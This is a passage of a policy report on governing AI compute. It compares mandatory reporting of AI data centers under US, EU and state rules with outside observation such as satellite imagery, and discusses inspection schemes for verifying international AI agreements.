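2. The department replies with detailed questions.
3. The company answers within 30 days. It has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this each quarter, and can stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

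The proposed notices could have given earlier warning of Colossus 2. xAI bought the main building in March 2025 and started the first cluster there in October. The company would probably have had to mention the cluster in its notice of 15 April, about four months before analysts published a count of the site's chillers. The notices would have added less warning for a site that depends on a utility, because they would have covered only the next six months. The application for Hyperion's gas plants, for example, became public years before the data center was due.

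The proposal did not require the department to ask about a cluster's location or computing power, although the order required companies to report both. The department's questions had to address four topics: training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of safety tests, and other information about safety or national security. The department could have added questions about location and computing power.

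The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Under the order, a company could have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between two data centers, but the proposal would have counted two sites with a fast enough connection as one cluster. This change matters more as developers start to train models across several sites. A company could still have avoided the duty by using slower connections, though these would also have slowed its training runs.

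The duty would have applied to anyone located in the United States and to the foreign branches of American companies, so it could have covered some of the data centers that US companies operate abroad.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

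The public would have learned almost nothing from these reports. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. The act forbids officials to publish that information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. Wilfully refusing to report is a crime under the act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would do little to deter a company building a $10 billion campus, but the possibility of prison might deter its managers.

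President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the proposal final.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Dividing the cluster threshold by the H100's 8-bit rate gives its size in H100-equivalents:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) = about 50,500 H100e

At 1,453 W each, that many H100s need about 73 MW of IT power. GB200s need about 43 MW for the same computing rate, based on the ratio of computing to power in the first phase of Colossus 2. One change of chip generation therefore lowered the threshold's equivalent in megawatts by about 40%.

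Whether a cluster reaches the threshold also depends on how a company counts operations. Neither the order nor the proposal specified whether to use 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, and the order didn't specify whether to count sparsity.

| How the company counts | H100s needed | IT power with H100s | GB200s needed | IT power with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no sparsity | 101,000 | 147 MW | 40,000 | 87 MW |
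| 8-bit, no sparsity | 50,500 | 73 MW | 20,000 | 43 MW |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 | 37 MW | 10,000 | 22 MW |

For the same chip, the largest performance figure is four times the smallest. The Commerce Department's proposal excluded sparsity, which would have cut the difference to a factor of two. It also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, as is usual in the industry. A company just below the threshold could still have argued for using 16-bit rates, but the phrase "theoretical maximum" would have been a good argument for using the fastest format the chips support.

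More sites cross a fixed threshold over time. If computing per watt keeps growing at its recent rate, the power needed to reach 10^20 operations a second will halve roughly every two years. Epoch AI's coverage estimate implies that the world now has about 33 million H100e, enough for some 650 clusters exactly at the threshold. The actual number of clusters that reach it is probably much lower, because much of the capacity is in very large sites. Colossus 2 had about 22 times the threshold in June 2026. Huawei's Horinger campus, at 1.6 times the threshold, would also qualify if it were under US jurisdiction and its buildings formed one cluster.

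The order's threshold for training runs, 10^26 operations, became outdated even faster. In 2024 the Commerce Department wrote that this threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about five times that many operations. At 35% utilisation, the first phase of Colossus 2 could reach 10^26 operations in six days.

The order allowed for this drift by requiring the department to update the technical conditions regularly. The department expected its updates to limit the number of companies that would have to report. This would have limited the paperwork, but raising the cluster threshold as the largest sites grew would also have exempted smaller clusters from reporting. Even after an update, a cluster just below the original threshold could still reach 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

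### Who has to report now

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What the public can see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | Operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT equipment | An EU database, directly or through a national scheme | National and EU totals, with labels for individual sites planned from 2027 | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU | The European Commission and national authorities | A list of the models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
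| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The public and the state's emergency services office | Safety policies and reports on new models | Up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers |
| Texas's large-load law | Customers requesting at least 75 MW at one site | The utility | Regional totals without customers' names | Disclosure is a condition of connection |

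None of these laws requires anyone to report a cluster's computing rate. The EU's energy rule comes closest to measuring a site's size, because it requires a figure for IT power.

### What European data centers report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what data center operators must report by 15 May each year about the previous calendar year. They must give each data center's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date, along with its floor area, IT power, total energy use and the energy used by its computers. They must also provide data on water, waste heat and renewable energy. They do not have to report the number or model of accelerators.

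The EU threshold of 500 kW is much lower than the one in the US order. It corresponds to about 340 H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 580 H100s. All four data centers that Clymer's image classifier missed would reach the EU threshold if they were in Europe, so a reporting duty has a clear advantage over satellite imagery for small sites.

Officials could also use the reports to find out how heavily a site runs, which is hard to tell from outside. A data center with 100 MW of IT power would use 876 GWh a year if its computers ran at full power all the time. If the operator reported 613 GWh for IT equipment, the average load was 70%. Guidi and colleagues had to assume a load because they had no such data. The operator of an empty building would report almost no energy use for computers, even if the building looked finished in satellite images.

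The figure for IT power has two weaknesses. If IT power changed during the year, operators report a weighted average, which understates a site that is growing quickly. If Colossus 2 were in the EU and had 239 MW for the first five months of the year and 946 MW for the other seven, its operator would report 651 MW, about a third less than the site had at the end of the year. Operators who can't determine the power of their installed equipment can instead report the maximum that the building can support, which can overstate the power of a partly empty site. They have to state which measure they used, so officials can tell whether a figure describes the installed equipment or the building's capacity.

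The reports also arrive late. A report on a site that opened in January 2026 would not be due until May 2027. If China or the United States had rules on the same schedule, officials there would have learned of most new clusters only after analysts had found them.

Officials would still have to work out which chips a site has, but the reported type of data center partly indicates who uses it. An "enterprise" data center serves only its operator's own needs, while a "co-hosting" one gives customers access to the operator's servers. Colossus 1 would probably have changed from enterprise to co-hosting when Anthropic started using it, but the report would not have named Anthropic.

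### Secrecy and the new labels

The regulation gives the Commission access to every report and each member state access to those from its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual data centers confidential, and the public gets only totals for each country and the EU. This is hard to reconcile with the Energy Efficiency Directive, on which the regulation is based. The directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their data centers, except where the law protects trade secrets. The regulation treats every individual figure as commercially sensitive, whether or not disclosing it would help a competitor.

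Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, reported that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had secured this clause, and that legal experts thought it could violate EU transparency rules. Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, reported that 35 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission in May 2026 to remove the clause.

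The European Commission drafted a partial exception to confidentiality before the press investigation. Its proposed rating scheme would give each reporting data center a public label, similar to the energy labels on household appliances. The draft *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), dated 26 March, would lift confidentiality for the information on the label but keep it for everything else.

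The accompanying draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), lists what the label would contain:

- **Identity:** the data center's name, type and operator, but not its owner.
- **Location:** a statistical region, which is usually much larger than a municipality.
- **Opening date:** the year and month when it started providing services.
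- **Size:** a category, not the figure in kilowatts.
- **Efficiency:** classes for energy and water use, from A to G, along with information on renewable energy and waste heat.

The name, operator and region would be very useful to an outside observer. Epoch AI found Amazon's campus in Canton after learning only which county to search. The opening date would also help the observer judge whether a finished building is running yet. The size category would be much less useful. Even a category that covered only 100 to 200 MW would leave a twofold uncertainty about power, on top of any uncertainty about which chips were inside. The efficiency class would help convert between IT and facility power. Class B, for example, means a PUE above 1.15 and no higher than 1.25. But the class describes a yearly average, not peak PUE.

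The scheme has changed since March. The law firm Linklaters' summary of the July draft, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), reports new indicators for nuclear power and a requirement to measure the computers' energy use at the racks. The Commission formally proposed the scheme on 21 September, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have two months to scrutinise the scheme before it could enter into force. The July draft set 15 August 2027 as the date for the first labels.

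Both the existing database and the labels depend on what operators report. The March draft provides for automatic checks in the database and lets member states review the reports, but it leaves compulsory certification or auditing for a later review. It exempts data centers that serve only defence and civil protection. Operators of sites under construction can choose whether to take part, so the labels would give no reliable warning of new data centers.

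EUDCA, the European data center industry's association, advises operators that the reporting duty applies across the EU but that national rules may differ. Ireland missed the first two reporting rounds, according to The Journal. Missing reports from a country with many large data centers would make the EU totals too low, and readers couldn't correct them without knowing which sites were absent.

### Training compute under the AI Act

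The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the amount of computing used for training, which is the quantity outsiders find hardest to estimate. They must also document how long the training took and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and give this documentation to the European Commission or national authorities on request. Some open-source models are exempt.

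The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the US order. The first phase of Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 operations in about 14 hours at 35% utilisation.

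An accurate document would replace an outsider's estimate, which for a single site has a plausible range of about 16-fold. The energy figure may add little as a check, though, because the Act lets a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption estimate it from the computing used. An estimate made that way can't independently confirm the amount of computing. A meter reading from the data center would be better evidence.

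The Act's duties apply to models that developers offer on the EU market, wherever the training takes place, so the Commission can get some information about American data centers that aren't in the EU's energy database. But the duties may not apply to a model that only the company's own researchers use, and the documentation doesn't have to cover the computing capacity that a developer uses for experiments or for answering users.

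### What remains in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the revoked order. Large developers must publish their safety policies, issue a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. They don't have to disclose where they trained the model or how much compute they used. An observer who learns that the act covers a model can therefore infer only that its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, which is a fifth of the estimated total for Grok 4.

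State electricity laws can reveal more about a site's size. Texas's Senate Bill 6, also from 2025, covers customers that want to connect at least 75 MW at one site. They must tell the utility about their backup generators and about any similar request elsewhere that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. Disclosing those other requests could reduce the double counting that makes grid forecasts unreliable. But the information goes to the utility, and the public still sees little beyond regional totals.

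Federal policy also sets a size threshold for AI data centers, but it determines which projects can get government support. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order of July 2025, defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists loans, grants and tax incentives among the possible support. A company that applies has to identify its project to the government, but a company that pays for its own campus does not have to apply.

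### Comparing the thresholds

The next table converts the site and cluster thresholds into the same units, assuming that the Texas and federal figures describe facility power and that peak PUE is 1.4.

| Threshold | IT power | Computing capacity with H100s | Computing capacity with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting: 500 kW of IT equipment | 0.5 MW | 340 H100e | 580 H100e |
| Texas large-load law: 75 MW | 54 MW | 37,000 H100e | 62,000 H100e |
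| Federal permitting order: 100 MW | 71 MW | 49,000 H100e | 83,000 H100e |
| Executive Order 14110: 10^20 operations a second | 73 MW with H100s, 43 MW with GB200s | 50,500 H100e | 50,500 H100e |

For sites that use H100s, the revoked reporting threshold, set in operations per second, and the current threshold for federal support, set in megawatts, apply at almost the same size. As chips do more computing per watt, sites reach the first threshold at lower power and can hold more computing before they reach the second. If a future law required companies to report data centers at 100 MW, a company that used GB200s instead of H100s could have about 70% more computing capacity without having to report it.

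## Whether reporting should replace or support outside observation

The case for making companies report their data centers rests on five premises:

1. Outside observation leaves important questions open.
2. The companies know the answers.
3. A legal duty would make them hand the answers over.
4. The answers would be true.
5. The benefits would exceed the costs.

The European Commission (2025) justified its energy reports by arguing that public debate lacked data on what data centers actually consume, so operators had to become more transparent. The weakest premise in the case for reporting is that the reports would be accurate, which is why most detailed proposals combine them with outside checks.

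### What a report could add

Jean-Paul Coussan, the Louisiana commissioner who opposed the subpoena for Meta's calculations, argued in effect that the public could already see enough. That is partly right for the location and rough size of a large campus, but images did not show that Anthropic had taken over Colossus 1, and sharper images would not have shown it either.

A report fills this gap only if the law requires it to cover use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests requiring cloud providers to tell the US export control agency twice a year how many operations each customer has used, with billing and utilisation records as evidence. This would give officials the quantities that outsiders find hardest to estimate.

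At Colossus 2, such a report would show how SpaceX, Anthropic and Google divide the site. It would not separate SpaceX's training from its work for Grok users, because SpaceX is its own customer. A law for self-built data centers would have to require operators to report that split.

### Missing and impossible figures in Europe

Europe's energy reports are a useful test of whether companies know their energy use and disclose it, and the early results were poor. About 770 facilities, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that some member states submitted nothing. It cites Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, who found that some facilities reported that their computers used more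 energy than the whole site, which is impossible.

Epoch AI has located 46% of the world's AI computing capacity without legal powers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of sites and the other a share of capacity, but a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete list.

Larger sites were also more likely to leave out key figures, at least in the Netherlands. The Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27% of the Dutch facilities that reported gave no total or IT energy use. These facilities had 48% of the reported space, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as the others.

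Some operators may not have known the answers, since a landlord may not measure how much power its tenants' servers use. A company that owns both the building and the chips can't easily claim this. SpaceX's prospectus gave the number and power of the processors in its first cluster at Colossus 2, so the company had those figures.

Weak administration is another explanation. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems' to collate data centre* quotes the Irish government saying it is working with the industry and the Commission on improvements. Regulators should find it easier to chase late reports from frontier AI companies, because the US Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its reporting thresholds.

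Poor reports can also delay other rules. The lobby group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) opposes minimum performance standards for data centers partly because there isn't yet reliable data from several rounds of reports. This is a reasonable objection to setting standards now, but accepting it gives operators who dislike standards less reason to report well.

### False and outdated declarations

A company could file its reports on time and still mislead officials, especially if no separate compute provider can check them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if nobody can find hidden facilities, officials will monitor only the computing that companies choose to show them.

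A legal duty to report would at least let the government punish false statements, but officials would still need a way to detect them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

An honest report can also become outdated quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of AI clusters that countries update at least every 90 days. In 2026, the rated capacity of the temporary turbines at Southaven doubled in about 90 days, so a register could have shown only half the true figure just before an update. During that time, aerial photographs helped outsiders correct xAI's earlier count.

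### Secrecy, security and burden

Meta opposed the Louisiana subpoena partly to protect business secrets. Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns a cluster and declaring how it is used. Declarations of use could include model weights and algorithms, which a rival could exploit directly. The location and size of a cluster are less sensitive, though a detailed expansion plan would still help a competitor.

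One compromise is to give regulators the full report and publish only part of it, as the EU's draft label does. The European Commission still calls the underlying duty "mandatory public reporting". Withholding figures makes errors harder to find, because researchers can't check those figures against satellite images.

A list of sites could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that this risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. That precedent supports sharing locations between governments, but not publishing them. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START I treaty put coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. Secrecy would do little to protect the largest AI campuses, since anyone can look up their locations in Epoch AI's database. The concern is stronger for smaller sites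 and for details such as building layouts.

The burden on smaller operators depends on the threshold. Scher and colleagues would cover clusters of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need about 23 kW, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues consider only clusters of thousands of chips, partly to avoid intruding on small operators, and suggest a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical. Even the highest of these thresholds would cover the largest self-built sites.

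But any fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips and algorithms improve, and lowering it to keep up would cover more small operators. Baker and colleagues accept that no scheme can contain a given capability forever. They would concentrate on the newest models, to give others time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. This keeps the burden low but stops monitoring of older capabilities.

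### The two approaches side by side

| Question | Outside observation | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist? | Usually clear for a large campus, often not below about 10 MW | Clear above the threshold, if the owner complies |
| How large is it? | IT power often within a factor of 1.4; chips by inference | Exact power and chip numbers, if the law asks for both |
| Is it running? | Sometimes clear from fans, heat or power records | Clear from energy use, but possibly months late |
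| Who uses it, and for what? | Rarely clear without contracts or company statements | Clear if the law asks, but hard to verify |

### Declare, check, inspect

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements would use both reporting and outside observation. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellite surveillance and five include reports on computing use.

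Suppose a company declares 50,000 GB200 chips, which need about 105 MW of IT power, but outsiders count enough cooling equipment for 200 MW. If their estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the true figure should be between 143 and 280 MW, so the declaration looks too low. The company might explain that the extra cooling is for a later phase. Officials could check this against the utility's meter readings and chip makers' sales records, then send an inspector to count the chips if the records disagreed.

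Outside checks can still miss a large amount of undeclared computing power. If the site had 200 MW of IT power and the company declared 150 MW, the images wouldn't reveal the difference. The undeclared 50 MW could run about 24,000 GB200s, equivalent to about 60,000 H100s. That exceeds the cluster threshold in the revoked US order, so officials need chip records and inspections even for sites that everyone can see.

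Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks:

- Did the chips do the declared work?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared clusters do any other large job?
- Is any large cluster missing from the declarations?

A company that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so strengthening the others would do little good. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could eventually cover all four checks.

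| Layer | What it is mainly meant to catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Attackers may be able to defeat current chips' security |
| Devices that copy data passing between chips | Hidden jobs and false descriptions of declared ones | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with repeats of declared work | Computing that the declaration leaves out | Key technical problems remain unsolved |
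| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation, including a hidden site | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in the company's account | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence work | Hidden sites and attempts to defeat the other layers | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Satellite images and public records only supplement these layers, but an owner who tries to evade them may have to let more people know about the data center. For example, an owner who hid one underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers.

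Baker and colleagues also propose a graduated response to ambiguous evidence. Officials would begin with requests for clarification and focused investigations. They could then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown, or impose partial penalties. This suits evidence from cooling equipment, which may be strong enough to justify a request for clarification but too weak to justify a fine.

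Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international halt to developing superintelligent AI. Their draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register their clusters and requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because their timetable schedules the smallest clusters for registration in the second year.

If there were credible evidence of a violation, inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours. Officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but the owner could stop a training run and delete records much faster.

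The initial council would consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to each inspection, so either could block a visit to its own territory. The treaty also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country. If a satellite search wrongly flagged 10,000 sites in one country, inspecting them all would take 500 years, so other evidence would have to narrow the list first.

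### Which parts anyone has tried

Governments and researchers have mostly tried the parts of this design separately. Europe collects declarations, but outsiders can't see the figures for individual sites. At Ajman and Southaven, where companies had no such reporting duty, outsiders used images to check the companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that US states and civil society groups use satellite images to check whether developers are meeting their legal obligations.

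Inspections need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. It argues that more physical access can often substitute for unfinished technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's designers consider that level not yet feasible.

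In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used chip security features to run confidential safety evaluations. The pilot is evidence that an outside body can test a model without seeing all of the company's secrets, but it doesn't show whether a company has declared all its chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world as evidence of how the owner uses the clusters. It does not cover finding undeclared clusters.

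### Where the arms control analogy holds

These designs draw heavily on arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. It combines records of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. But Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. In Iran's case, member states supplied satellite images and documents about undeclared uranium enrichment. Outside evidence has therefore mattered even where declarations and inspectors already existed.

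After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 and issued regulations to make American companies comply. It could bind AI companies in a similar way, so private ownership of data centers is not a decisive difference between the two cases.

The analogy is weaker for counting, because inspectors can learn less about what a country could do from the number of its AI chips than from the number of its missiles. They would also need evidence of what the chips are used for.

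A government also has more power over a company in its own country than over another state. It can require reports by law, demand sales records and send investigators without having to negotiate a limit of 20 visits a year.

But a domestic regulator may be less willing to use that power. Rival states have a strong interest in catching each other's violations, while a regulator may want the project to succeed. Mississippi's regulator accepted that xAI's temporary turbines needed no permit, Louisiana's commission cancelled the subpoena to Meta, and the US Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit against xAI. In all three cases, outside groups pressed for more scrutiny. A confidential declaration under a domestic law might therefore reach only officials who would rather not check it, whereas one made under an arms treaty still reaches a rival that wants to.
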